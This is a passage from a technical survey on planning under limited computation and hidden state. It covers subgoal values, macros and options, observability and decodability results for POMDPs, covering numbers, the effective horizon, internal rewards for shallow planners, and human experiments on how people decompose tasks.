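If part of the state is hidden, the value of a subgoal depends on the agent's belief. One example is the robot that can't tell whether it has picked up the key and can't come back once it leaves. If it leaves after one attempt, it has the key with probability 0.5, and its position is worth 0.5 × 0.656 = 0.328 points. After ten attempts, the probability is 0.999 and the position is worth 0.655. The values differ even if the robot holds the key in both cases and is in the same place with the same battery level, because they depend on how likely it is to have the key, given what it has done.

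Splitting the search is also less effective when the state is hidden. With two actions and two observations, five steps can produce 4^5 = 1,024 histories, and each may lead to a different belief, so a list of ten candidates per boundary is unlikely to cover the beliefs the agent may reach.

The error bound for lookahead still holds if e is the largest error over all beliefs, but the agent normally doesn't know that error. A program can instead compute an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that, if the two bounds never differ by more than ε, an agent that looks one step ahead with either of them loses at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is 11ε, so a gap of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 0.11 points.

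### Subgoals that the agent has to undo

A task may have obvious subgoals that an agent can't achieve one after another without disturbing earlier ones. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, whose goal divides naturally into one subgoal per piece. All known methods for solving it displace pieces already in place and restore them later, so an agent that refused to move finished pieces would get stuck.

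Korf's solution is to store *macros*, fixed sequences of moves. In the eight-puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame, the subgoals are to put the blank square in its place, then tile 1, then tile 2 and so on. A macro moves the next tile into place and may disturb earlier tiles, but it puts them back by the end. The program needs one macro for each wrong position the next tile can be in. That makes 8 for the blank, 7 for tile 1, 6 for tile 2 and so on down to 2 for tile 6, after which the last two tiles are automatically right. These 35 macros can solve all 181,440 solvable arrangements without search.

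The table of macros is small because each macro works regardless of where the unplaced tiles are. It stores actions rather than values. The solutions can be longer than necessary because the program always places the tiles in the same order.

### Regions with several exits

Chance makes it harder to split a task, because an agent that heads for one subgoal may end up somewhere else. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) analyses how much an agent can save by dividing a problem into regions, such as the floors of a building where a robot collects rubbish. The *exit states* of a region are the states just outside it that the agent can step into. When the agent plans within a floor, all it needs to know about the rest of the building is the value of each exit state.

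At the start, these values are unknown. The method of Wen and colleagues therefore tries several possible lists of exit values, which they call *exit profiles*:

1. For each type of floor and each profile, the program finds the best policy for moving around the floor until the robot leaves. A policy of this kind, with rules about where it can start and stop, is called an *option*.
2. It computes how much reward each option collects on average and how likely the robot is to leave by each exit.
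3. It then solves a smaller MDP, whose states are the exit states and the starting state and whose actions are the options.

Suppose a building has 100 floors of 100 states each, with two actions, two exits per floor and about 200 exit states in total. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas of Wen and colleagues give about 20 billion operations for value iteration on the whole building. With two profiles per floor, their method takes 430 million operations if all the floors are different and 12 million if they are all the same, because the program can then reuse the options. Splitting the building into floors cuts the number of operations by a factor of 47, and reusing the options cuts it by another factor of about 35.

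Two profiles are enough to find an optimal policy if, under any fixed policy, the robot's exit is always known in advance. Each profile gives one exit a value higher than anything the robot could collect on the floor, and the other a value of zero. The resulting options include the best way to leave by each exit.

If chance affects where the robot leaves, the best policy may depend on how the exit values compare, and the program may need many more profiles. Let Δ be the most the robot can lose on one floor because no profile exactly matches the true exit values. The total loss is then at most Δ times the number of exit states. If the robot can earn up to 1,000 points and we want to guarantee a loss of at most 50, Δ can be at most 0.25. Wen and colleagues show that a grid of profiles achieves this if it contains a value within 0.125 of every possible exit value. By their formula, the grid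 could need up to 8,000 values per exit, or 64 million profiles for two exits, and the method could take almost 20,000 times as much work as ordinary value iteration. They describe grids as efficient when regions have very few exits, for example up to three, but that depends on how much loss we can accept.

An agent that has stored the correct exit values needs only one profile for its current floor, and planning within that floor takes about 2 million operations. This corresponds to the 32 plans in the example without chance.

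Wen and colleagues assume that the agent knows from the start how to divide the building and which floors are alike. For the simplest version of their formulas for planning computation, they also assume that an optimal policy never returns to the same state.

### Finding the best shortcuts

Finding the subgoals can be harder than solving the planning problem itself. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied which options an agent should add to its ordinary actions so that value iteration finishes in as few rounds as possible. They mostly considered *point options*, which start in one state and end in another. An option that leads from a state to the goal gives value iteration the right value for that state in the first round, so it has the same effect as storing that value.

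Jinnai and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of point options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of rounds is NP-hard, even if actions are deterministic and the whole problem is given in explicit tables. Planning without options takes polynomial time in that case, so finding the smallest set is harder than planning without options, unless P = NP.

Their proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest groups that together include every item. Suppose the items are 1 to 5 and the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. Jinnai and colleagues make each item and each group a state. An agent can step from an item to any group that contains it, then to a copy of that group, and then to the goal. The goal is three steps from each item, so value iteration needs three rounds. It can finish in two only if the agent can step from every item to a group that has a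 shortcut to the goal. The smallest number of shortcuts that achieves this equals the smallest number of groups that covers all the items, which is two here.

If the results of actions are certain, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set of options at most about log n times larger than necessary, where n is the size of the problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do fundamentally better. If the results are random, then under a slightly stronger assumption, hardly any fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than the trivial method of returning every candidate option. Repeatedly adding the best single option doesn't work well. In one example with six states, the best single option isn't part of the best pair.

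The researchers tested their approximation algorithms on small grids. In a grid of four rooms, the best options started close to the doorways, which supports the common practice of using bottlenecks as subgoals. They describe their algorithms as impractical for planning because computing the options takes more work than solving the original problem. They also did not count the computation needed to work out what each option does. This gives little reason to search for the *best* options for a single task. An agent with many related tasks could spread the work over all of them, although Jinnai and colleagues proved that finding the best set for a range of tasks is NP-hard too. A designer who only wants some useful subgoals can still use rules of thumb, such as looking for doorways, or let a program learn them.

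### Learning subgoals from failed searches

Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, trained neural networks to suggest subgoals for puzzles and similar problems in which actions have certain results. Their method builds on Levin tree search, which uses a learned policy to decide which action sequences to try first. If the policy gives a sequence of d actions the probability π, the program gives that sequence the cost

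$$\frac{d+1}{\pi}$$

and always continues with the cheapest one. The program never examines more sequences than the cost of the solution. To see why, consider the sequences at which its search tree ends when it reaches a solution with cost c. Each has d + 1 ≤ cπ, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so their values of d + 1 add up to at most c. Every sequence in the tree is one of these or the beginning of one, which means the tree contains at most c sequences.

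For a solution of 40 steps, the guarantee depends heavily on how good the policy is. If the policy gives each correct action a probability of 0.8, the program examines at most about 308,000 sequences. The limit falls to about 2,800 at a probability of 0.9 and to 61 at 0.99. If the policy chooses between two actions at random, the limit is 45 trillion.

Tuero and colleagues use subgoals to improve this policy. One network generates several states that the agent might aim for. A second gives the probability of each action for each subgoal, and a third assigns each subgoal a weight. If the weights are 0.8 for fetching the key and 0.2 for going to the charger, and the action "drive" has probability 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second, its overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The search can also use a further network's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

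Earlier systems with learned subgoals, such as kSubS from 2021, jump from one proposed subgoal to the next, and some can miss a solution. Tuero and colleagues still search one action at a time and use subgoals only to guide the search, so a bad subgoal can slow the search but can't make it miss a solution. Their method also doesn't need a collection of solved problems, because it can learn from failed searches that a program trained only on solutions would have to discard. When a search runs out of time, the program groups the states it visited into clusters, with many connections within each cluster and few between them. It then picks states from neighbouring clusters and trains the networks on the paths between them.

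In Tuero and colleagues' experiments, the method needed substantially fewer search steps to learn good policies than other programs trained by repeated search. It also learned to solve problems in domains where HIPS-ε, an earlier system that searches from subgoal to subgoal, failed. They had expected HIPS-ε to struggle where its network can't predict subgoal states accurately, because the search may then aim for states that it can't reach. The guarantee for Levin tree search requires only that the combined policy give the actions of some solution a high enough probability, not that the subgoals be accurate.

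## Which properties make long or partly hidden problems tractable?

The hardness proofs rely on contrived problems, such as setting the variables of a formula while one of its clauses stays hidden. Warehouse robots don't face such problems, so it is reasonable to object that the proofs have little bearing on real planning. To be complete, the objection needs a proof that some property found in real tasks but not in the contrived ones makes planning easier.

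In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out that the agent gets no observations about the hidden state in the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's reductions. They therefore ask how hard planning is when every observation is at least somewhat informative.

### Observations that tell beliefs apart

Their condition, *observability*, compares any two beliefs b and b′ with the predictions they give for the next observation. A problem is observable with margin κ if, for every pair of beliefs,

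$$\sum_{o}\big|\Pr(o\mid b)-\Pr(o\mid b')\big|\;\ge\;\kappa\sum_{s}\big|b(s)-b'(s)\big|.$$

The paper writes γ for the margin, but in this report γ is the discount factor. The machine that makes high-quality products with probability 0.8 when it is good and 0.2 when it is worn has a margin of 0.6. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a margin of 0.5. The condition doesn't restrict what actions do, which makes it attractive to designers, who often can't change how a system behaves but can add better sensors.

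If observations are informative, an agent can forget old ones. Suppose one owner of the machine knows its history and correctly puts the probability that it is good at 0.9, while another has forgotten the history and starts from 0.5. Both then see the same product. If its quality is high, their probabilities rise to 0.973 and 0.8, and the gap narrows from 0.4 to 0.173. If its quality is poor, they fall to 0.692 and 0.2, and the gap widens to 0.492. High quality is more likely, so the gap shrinks to 0.256 on average.

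In general, the gap between two beliefs about the hidden state shrinks on average with each observation if we measure it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average gap after an observation equals the gap before it minus the gap between the two predictions of the observation. Observability guarantees that the predictions differ whenever the beliefs do. Actions can't widen the gap, because both beliefs go through the same transition probabilities. This argument shows only that the gap shrinks slowly, so Golowich and colleagues used a different measure to prove that it shrinks exponentially on average.

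Their planner therefore remembers only the last L actions and observations, and acts as if every state had been equally likely before that. It runs backward induction with one stored value for each possible window of L steps. With two actions, two observations and a window of ten steps, there are 4^10 windows, about a million, whereas the agent could have seen up to 4^29 histories by the end of a 30-step task. For S states, A actions, O observations, a horizon of H steps and an error of at most ε, the running time is

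$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4},$$

where C is a constant. This is *quasi-polynomial*, which means that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial count is 1,000^10, or 10^30, while 2^1,000 is about 10^301. The method also produces policies of quasi-polynomial size. Golowich and colleagues proved that POMDPs in general have no near-optimal policies that short, under a standard assumption about complexity classes.

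The constant is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. The proof shows that the bound on the gap is multiplied by at most 1 − κ⁴/2^40 at each step. For the machine, the bound takes almost six trillion steps to halve, although the actual gap fell by more than a third after one product. A designer would have to find by experiment how short the window can be.

### Why nobody expects a polynomial-time method

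Golowich and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can run much faster than quasi-polynomial time if the *exponential time hypothesis* holds. This is the unproved but widely used assumption that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, even when each clause has only three conditions.

Their proof again hides a clause from the agent, but adds a sensor that sometimes reveals it. With 100 variables and a margin of 1/4, a round works as follows:

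1. The process picks a clause at random.
2. The agent sets five variables per step, so it takes 20 steps to set all of them.
3. At each step, the sensor shows the true state, including the clause, with probability 1/4. Otherwise it shows a random state.
4. If the agent's values don't satisfy the clause, it loses its only reward, which it would have received at the very end.

The sensor fails at all 20 steps of a round with probability 0.003. The agent then knows nothing about the clause, so it may fail the round if no assignment satisfies the formula. Repeating the round about 44 billion times keeps the agent's chance of success below 1/2 in that case. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can succeed every time. The number of rounds, and so the size of the planning problem, grows exponentially in only the square root of the number of variables. A planner that runs much faster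 than quasi-polynomial time could therefore solve satisfiability fast enough to contradict the hypothesis.

It is not enough for observations to separate every pair of *states*. Suppose there are three clauses and four symbols, and each clause has two states, between which the process picks at random at each step:

| Clause | Symbols in its first state | Symbols in its second state |
|---|---|---|
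| 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two of the six states share at most one symbol, so they are easy to tell apart. But an agent that doesn't know which of a clause's two states it is in sees each symbol with probability 1/4 whatever the clause, so it learns nothing about the clause. Golowich and colleagues use this idea to show that planning takes exponential time under the weaker condition, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

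### A condition that a program can check

Observability requires at least as many possible observations as states, and *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proves that computing the best margin for a given sensor is NP-hard. The paper proposes a weaker condition. A problem is *decodable* with probability ρ if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. A linear program can find the best rule and its ρ in polynomial time.

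The observability margin can be zero even when ρ is positive. In the corridor of four squares, where the agent can recognise only the goal, the margin is zero because the other three squares look the same. But guessing at random among those three is right a third of the time, so ρ is 1/3. A margin of κ, however, always implies that ρ is at least κ²/9.

Dobson and colleagues proved that near-optimal planning takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ. If the agent guesses the state at every step, at least one of its recent guesses is very likely to be right. If it knew which one, it could compute its belief from that point on without any older history. Since it doesn't, it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. This short list summarises any influence the distant past may still have on the belief. The lower bound for observable problems applies here too, because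 every problem with a fixed margin is also decodable with a fixed ρ.

For the corridor, with 1,000 steps and a total error of 0.1 points, the formula requires a record of 106 steps. There are more than 10^127 such records, so the guarantee is far from practical. Because the corridor has only four squares, a plain grid of beliefs would need far fewer entries. The theorem becomes useful only as the number of states grows, because the size of the grid grows exponentially with that number.

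Researchers have also used observability for agents that must learn the model and for groups of agents. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that quasi-polynomial methods are known to work for groups only when the agents also share some information.

### Few different beliefs

In 2003, researchers introduced Tag as a challenge problem for POMDP planners. A robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells and sees it only when both are in the same cell. The problem has 870 states, so a belief is a list of 870 probabilities. Two years later, a planner found a good policy for Tag in less than a minute. Hsu, Lee and Rong set out to explain why in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*

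One measure of difficulty is the *covering number*, the smallest number of beliefs such that every belief the agent can reach is within a distance δ of one of them. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A planner can search the tree of possible futures and, when it reaches a belief within δ of one already evaluated at the same depth, reuse the stored value. This is safe because nearby beliefs have nearly equal optimal values. For discounted problems, the planner's running time is polynomial in the covering number.

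For the good-or-worn machine, with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the planner searches 51 steps deep and treats two beliefs as the same if their probabilities of "good" differ by less than about 0.00028. It stores at most 3,601 values per level, or about 184,000 in total. The full tree has about 5 × 10^30 histories at its last level.

Hsu and colleagues list several features that keep the covering number small:

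- **Visible features.** In Tag, the robot always knows its own cell, so only the target's position is uncertain.
- **Beliefs with few possibilities.** An informative observation may leave only a handful of states with any probability.
- **Smooth beliefs.** If actions are very imprecise and observations uninformative, the probabilities vary gradually from state to state, and a few numbers can describe them.
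- **Moves whose order doesn't matter.** In open terrain, a robot that moves north and then east has the same belief as one that moves east and then north. Ten moves in four directions then give 286 beliefs instead of about a million, if the robot makes no observations on the way.

A designer can use the first of these to get a bound in advance. For Tag, the bound is 30 × (30/δ)^30, or about 6 × 10^75 with a coarse δ of 0.1. The same counting method gives about 10^3427 for arbitrary lists of 870 probabilities. The covering number explains why Tag is much easier than its number of states suggests, but this bound doesn't explain how a program solved it in under a minute. The true covering number may be far smaller, but Hsu and colleagues did not know an efficient way to find a good cover of the reachable beliefs. One of their algorithms builds a cover gradually by simulation, until new runs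 stop producing beliefs outside the cover.

Hsu and colleagues proved that even approximate planning is still NP-hard when few beliefs can arise under an *optimal* policy. A planner that is given a suitable cover of those beliefs, however, can ignore the rest and find a good value in polynomial time. Much of the difficulty lies in finding out where good plans go, as with the candidate states that split a long search into stretches.

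Observability doesn't guarantee a small covering number. Golowich and colleagues describe an observable problem in which no cover of subexponential size comes close to every reachable belief. Their planner still works because its approximate beliefs are close to the true ones on average.

### When a shallow search is enough

A visible state doesn't always make a long task easy, as the tree with one rewarded leaf shows. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked why programs that learn by trial and error nevertheless do well in many games that last for hundreds of steps. They define difficulty by means of a simple algorithm:

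1. From the current step, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the end, and repeat this m times.
3. Average the total rewards, and fix the first action of the best sequence.
4. Move on to the next step and do the same.

With A actions available, a search that tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m random continuations runs mA^k continuations, or A^(k + log_A m). The *effective horizon*, h, is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For a task that lasts T steps, the algorithm needs T²A^h simulated steps, whereas the worst case grows as A^T.

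Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the agent earns 1 point for each correct action. If it plays at random after the first step, it expects 10.5 points if its first action was correct and 9.5 if it was wrong. About 32 random continuations per action are enough to detect this one-point difference reliably at every step, so the effective horizon is at most 1 + log₂ 32 = 6. The same bound holds if the agent receives all its points at the end. But if only one exact sequence of 20 actions earns a reward, random play after a correct first action succeeds about once in half a million attempts, and the effective horizon is around 20.

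The effective horizon therefore differs from the discount horizon, which depends only on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the chosen accuracy. All three versions of this task have the same discount horizon if they share those settings. Laidlaw and colleagues did not discount rewards in their experiments.

To measure the effective horizon, they wrote out complete tables for 155 deterministic problems: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from Procgen (a set of generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds. The horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps. They then trained two standard learning programs for five million steps on each problem. PPO gradually adjusts a policy, while DQN learns the values of actions. In about two thirds of the problems, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action with the best average result under random play afterwards. PPO did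 much better on these:

| Is it optimal to act on the values of random play? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 problems | 24 problems |
| No | 15 problems | 36 problems |

The effective horizon also predicted how long training took. For PPO, the rank correlation between predicted and actual training time was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula, and the typical prediction was off by a factor of 31 instead of 7.2 × 10^10. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this problem in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula predicts about 10^25 steps. The effective horizon predicted the effects of changing the rewards less well. When the researchers added rewards for intermediate progress to the grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes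 in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps did better, at 0.70.

These experiments also give a rare count of how often hard instances occur. At least one of the two programs found an optimal policy in 119 of the 155 problems, and neither did in the other 36 (23%). But the problems were not a random sample of tasks: all were deterministic and came from benchmarks for learning programs. The researchers also needed problems whose tables they could write out, so they shortened some of the games. Another method might have quickly solved the problems that neither program solved within five million steps.

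The effective horizon is hard to check beforehand because calculating it requires the full table of states, and anyone who has that table can solve the problem by backward induction. A designer without the table can run the simple algorithm and see how well it does. Laidlaw and colleagues did this on seven full-length Atari games, and the algorithm beat both learning programs in two games and at least one of them in three more. The effective horizon also doesn't account for generalisation, an agent's ability to use what worked in one state in similar ones.

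### Choosing from a limited set of policies

A planner can also limit its search to policies of a restricted kind, such as those with little memory, and look for the best of them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, showed how to compare a huge number of policies with the same simulated data. Simulated runs of one policy are of little use for evaluating another once the two policies choose different actions. Their method therefore simulates both actions at every point, which produces a tree. Any deterministic policy follows exactly one path through each tree, so the planner can evaluate every such policy on the same set of trees.

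Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are a million policies. By a standard bound on averages, about 382,000 trees of depth 51 are enough to estimate the value of every policy to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. The policy with the highest estimate then has a value within 0.2 of the best in the set. For a trillion policies, 659,000 trees are enough. The number of trees needed doesn't depend on how many states or observations the problem has.

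For an infinite set of policies, the number of trees grows with the set's *VC dimension*, the largest number of histories to which the policies can assign the two actions in every possible combination. If each policy compares a weighted sum of the current sensor readings with a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. A designer can often work out the VC dimension in advance.

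The remaining computation grows exponentially with the discount horizon, and a full tree of depth 51 has about 4.5 × 10^15 nodes. A program can avoid most of this work by simulating only the necessary paths. Evaluating one policy on 382,000 trees then takes about 19 million simulated steps, but checking a million policies one by one takes up to a million times as many. Kearns and colleagues also mention a method by Ng and Jordan that draws all the random numbers in advance, as DESPOT does. The number of random sequences required grows only polynomially with the horizon, but the designer must be able to control the simulator's random numbers.

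Finding the best policy in a large set is still hard in general, as the theorems about small policies imply. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the set contains a good policy, since the best policy without memory may be much worse than the best one overall.

### Do open-ended tasks have these properties?

An agent that handles a company's purchases for a year may deal with a supplier that will soon go bankrupt but looks exactly like a healthy one today. The observability margin is then zero, even though a month of late deliveries might reveal the trouble, because the condition concerns single observations. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a version of the condition that covers several steps would also make planning easier.

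Decodability helps little if much is hidden at once. If twenty yes/no facts about suppliers don't affect today's observation, no rule can guarantee a better than 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing them all. The formula of Dobson and colleagues then requires a record of millions of steps, longer than the task. The company could pay for audits that reveal some of the facts, and each revealed fact doubles the best possible ρ.

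The covering number may be more favourable, because it can stay small when the hidden parts of the task have little effect on one another. A belief about twenty yes/no facts is generally a list of about a million probabilities, but if the facts are independent, twenty probabilities describe it completely. Observations that connect the facts, such as a delay that either of two suppliers could have caused, remove this independence.

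An agent that bought things at random would rarely run a company well, so the effective horizon is probably long under random play. But Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also allows the continuations to come from a trained policy. They started PPO from such policies in 82 of their problems, and the recalculated effective horizon accurately predicted how training time changed. So a task with a long effective horizon for an untrained agent can have a short one for an agent that already does most things reasonably well.

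## Do planners with limited computing power store the worth of subgoals?

People sometimes store the worth of subgoals. In a small experiment, participants looked one step ahead and then relied on a remembered value, and they did so more when they had less time to choose. Other experiments on limited planners mostly show them storing sequences of actions, or searching afresh and passing through useful intermediate states.

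An agent may behave the same way in all these cases on a familiar task, but changing the task can show which one applies. Suppose someone changes the lock so that the robot's key no longer fits. A robot that knows this and searches afresh stops fetching the key at once, while one with a stored value for "holds the key" keeps fetching it until experience lowers the value. If someone instead moves the key to another room, both robots can fetch it from there, but a robot that has stored a sequence of moves drives to the old room.

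### Giving a shallow planner a different reward

A planner that can't look far enough ahead to find any reward has no basis for preferring one action to another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether a designer can help such a planner by giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own. Their simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer cares only about the number of worms eaten. The bird sees the whole grid, learns from experience what its actions do, and at every step runs a new search to a fixed depth. In the worst case, it has to look 8 steps ahead to find a worm.

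A bird that looks three steps ahead when the worm is seven steps away rates all its actions at zero and moves at random. The researchers therefore gave it a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same state. This expression equals 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.98 for one last taken 50 steps ago. The bonus makes the bird explore systematically instead of wandering back and forth.

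Sorg and colleagues tested every planning depth from 0 to 9 and looked for the best mix of bonus and designer's reward at each. At depth 0 the bonus made no difference, because the bird acts at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths the bonus helped a great deal. In some of these cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird without it that looked two steps further ahead. From depth 8 the bonus no longer helped, because the bird could already plan optimally for the designer's reward.

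So a limited planner can benefit from a goal that a stronger planner doesn't need, but the experiment doesn't show that such a planner stores the value of subgoals. The bonus favours whatever the bird hasn't done lately and doesn't give any place a lasting value. The bird stores only a model of the grid and a record of its recent actions, and computes everything else from scratch.

The same bonus also helped when the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it. In this experiment the bird searched to a practically unlimited depth, but it planned as if it could see the whole state:

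| Bird | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Plans for the designer's reward | about 116,000 |
| Acts at random | 167 |
| Plans for the best internal reward | 13 |
| Learns a POMDP model and plans with beliefs | 9 |

Deep search did worse than random movement here because the bird's model left out where it had already looked. The bonus made up for most of this by drawing the bird towards places it had not visited for a while.

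Another of their experiments comes closer to storing the worth of a subgoal. An agent has to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line, and it learns the values of its actions instead of searching. The designer's reward depends only on how long the tip takes to get high enough, whereas the best internal reward was roughly the tip's height minus 0.1. This internal reward improved learning at every level of detail in the agent's stored values except the coarsest. The agent stores values here, and the height reward gives it credit for partial progress, but the researchers supplied the idea that height matters.

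They also found the right weights by simulating many agents beforehand, so the agent's savings in computation depended on that earlier work. A follow-up paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), presents a method that can gradually improve the internal reward while the agent is running.

### One step of search, then a remembered value

*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people combine a short search with stored values, as many game-playing programs do. Participants chose between two pictures to reach one of two second-stage states, then chose again to reach one of four final states. Each choice had its usual result with probability 0.7 and an unusual one with probability 0.3. Only one final state held a point, which stayed there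 for about five rounds before moving to another final state.

Someone who plans all the way makes the first choice that is most likely to lead back to the final state with the point. Someone who looks one step ahead and then uses a stored value tries to get back to the second-stage state that came before the point, even if an unusual result after that state produced it. A person who acts purely from habit repeats the first choice that preceded the point. After a rewarded round, the three strategies therefore predict different first choices:

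| Results in the rewarded round | Full search | One step, then a stored value | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, then unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Each person played about 400 rounds. In both groups, a mixture of full search and one-step search with a stored value explained the first choices best, and pure habit did not contribute to them. The stored value had significantly more weight in the group with less time.

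A shortened search alone can't explain these results. The first stage never gives a reward, so a person who looked only one step ahead and had no stored value would rate both pictures at zero and choose between them at random.

This is good evidence that people store a value for an intermediate state. Relying on this value also had an expected drawback, since it could lead people back to a second-stage state when the point was easier to reach from the other one. But the groups were small, and contrary to the prediction, time pressure did not strengthen the stored-value pattern after rounds without a point. The task also fixed the intermediate states in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that people choose subgoals and then remember what they are worth.

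*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) suggests, according to Keramati and colleagues, that people plan towards goals and that a reward makes them more likely to aim for the same goal again. Such people would store a value for the goal but search for a way to reach it each time. Keramati and colleagues add that this account can't explain their own results, because it predicts nearly the same choices as pure habit.

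### Reusing parts of earlier plans

People also save computation by storing actions. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) asked participants to plan three to five moves between six states. Participants gained or lost points with each move. Most amounts were small, but they lost 70 points on each of three moves and gained 140 for moving from state 1 to state 2.

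*How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), a commentary on the experiment, describes how the participants simplified the problem. They tended to ignore anything that came after a large loss. They split longer tasks into shorter parts, most of which ended with the 140-point move, and reused sequences of moves from earlier rounds.

These shortcuts lost participants few points. From state 5, the best route with five moves is 5–1–2–5–1–2. It takes the 140-point move twice and a 70-point loss three times, for a total of 70 points. Participants most often chose the second-best route, worth 60. The best route starts with a large loss, so a person who stops searching at large losses would rarely get past its first move. The route participants preferred also earns more points than the best route by the end of its first part.

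The reused parts are stored action sequences. Peter Dayan, one of the researchers, describes this reuse in the abstract of a 2015 talk, *Heuristics of Control*, as "the storage and direct reproduction of sequences of actions arising from search". Different people reused different sequences, depending on their early experience with the task. There would be no reason to expect these differences if people searched afresh every time.

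It is less clear whether the participants stored a value for their subgoal. The move to state 2 earned them 140 points immediately, so they could aim for it without remembering how useful it was for the rest of the task. Daniel and colleagues point out that people might not divide a task so efficiently without such an obvious reward.

### Choosing places to plan through

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, studied subgoals that earn nothing in themselves. Their theory is that people choose subgoals that make planning cheaper without making the route much longer. For a trip to a goal g, the value of being at place s is

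$$V_g(s)=\max_{z}\big[R(s,z)+V_g(z)\big],\qquad V_g(g)=0,$$

where z is either a subgoal or the goal itself. R(s, z) is negative and counts both the length of the path from s to z and the computation needed to find it. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average value over all the trips a person may have to make.

Suppose the shortest way from your office to the post office takes 6 steps, but finding it takes 40 units of computation. A route through a café you know well takes 7 steps and 16 units. If a route loses one point for each step and each unit of computation, the direct route scores −46 and the café route −23. How much a subgoal saves also depends on the search method. In one of the researchers' simulations, a halfway subgoal reduced the work for two systematic searches but increased it for a random walk, which was likely to reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

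The researchers tested the theory by having 806 participants learn their way around networks of eight places. They drew 30 networks at random from 1,676 suitable ones. They arranged the places at random around a circle and, during each trip, showed only the links from the participant's current place, so nobody could read a route off the screen. After 30 longer trips and some short ones, each person answered 21 questions, mostly about which place they would visit on the way or choose as a subgoal.

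The researchers compared several theories of why people divide tasks. The theory that people want to reduce the computation needed for a search that uses little memory predicted the answers best. It did better than theories in which people look for clusters of places or for a compact description of the best routes. A simple rule, choosing places that lie on many shortest paths, did better still. In a street of five houses, for example, the middle house lies between 4 of the 6 pairs of other houses, and each of its neighbours lies between 3. This rule gives nearly the same subgoals as the theory about reducing computation. But applying it exactly means finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places, and nobody knows how people approximate it. People were not just naming the places they had visited most often, since that explanation fitted their answers less well.

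Correa and colleagues' model keeps a list of useful places but starts a new search on every trip, so only the list carries over to a trip with a different goal. Participants said which places they would plan through but not how much those places were worth, so their answers can't show whether they had stored any values.

People's answers were also only loosely related to the routes they took. When a trip had several equally short routes, 75.4% of the routes people took passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The instructions had suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they use them.

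In an earlier experiment by Alec Solway and others, reported in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, ten people planned deliveries in a town whose two halves were joined by a bottleneck. When asked to mark all the places on the shortest route in any order, they tended to mark the bottleneck first. This suggests they settled on the subgoal before they filled in the steps.

### Does practice replace search?

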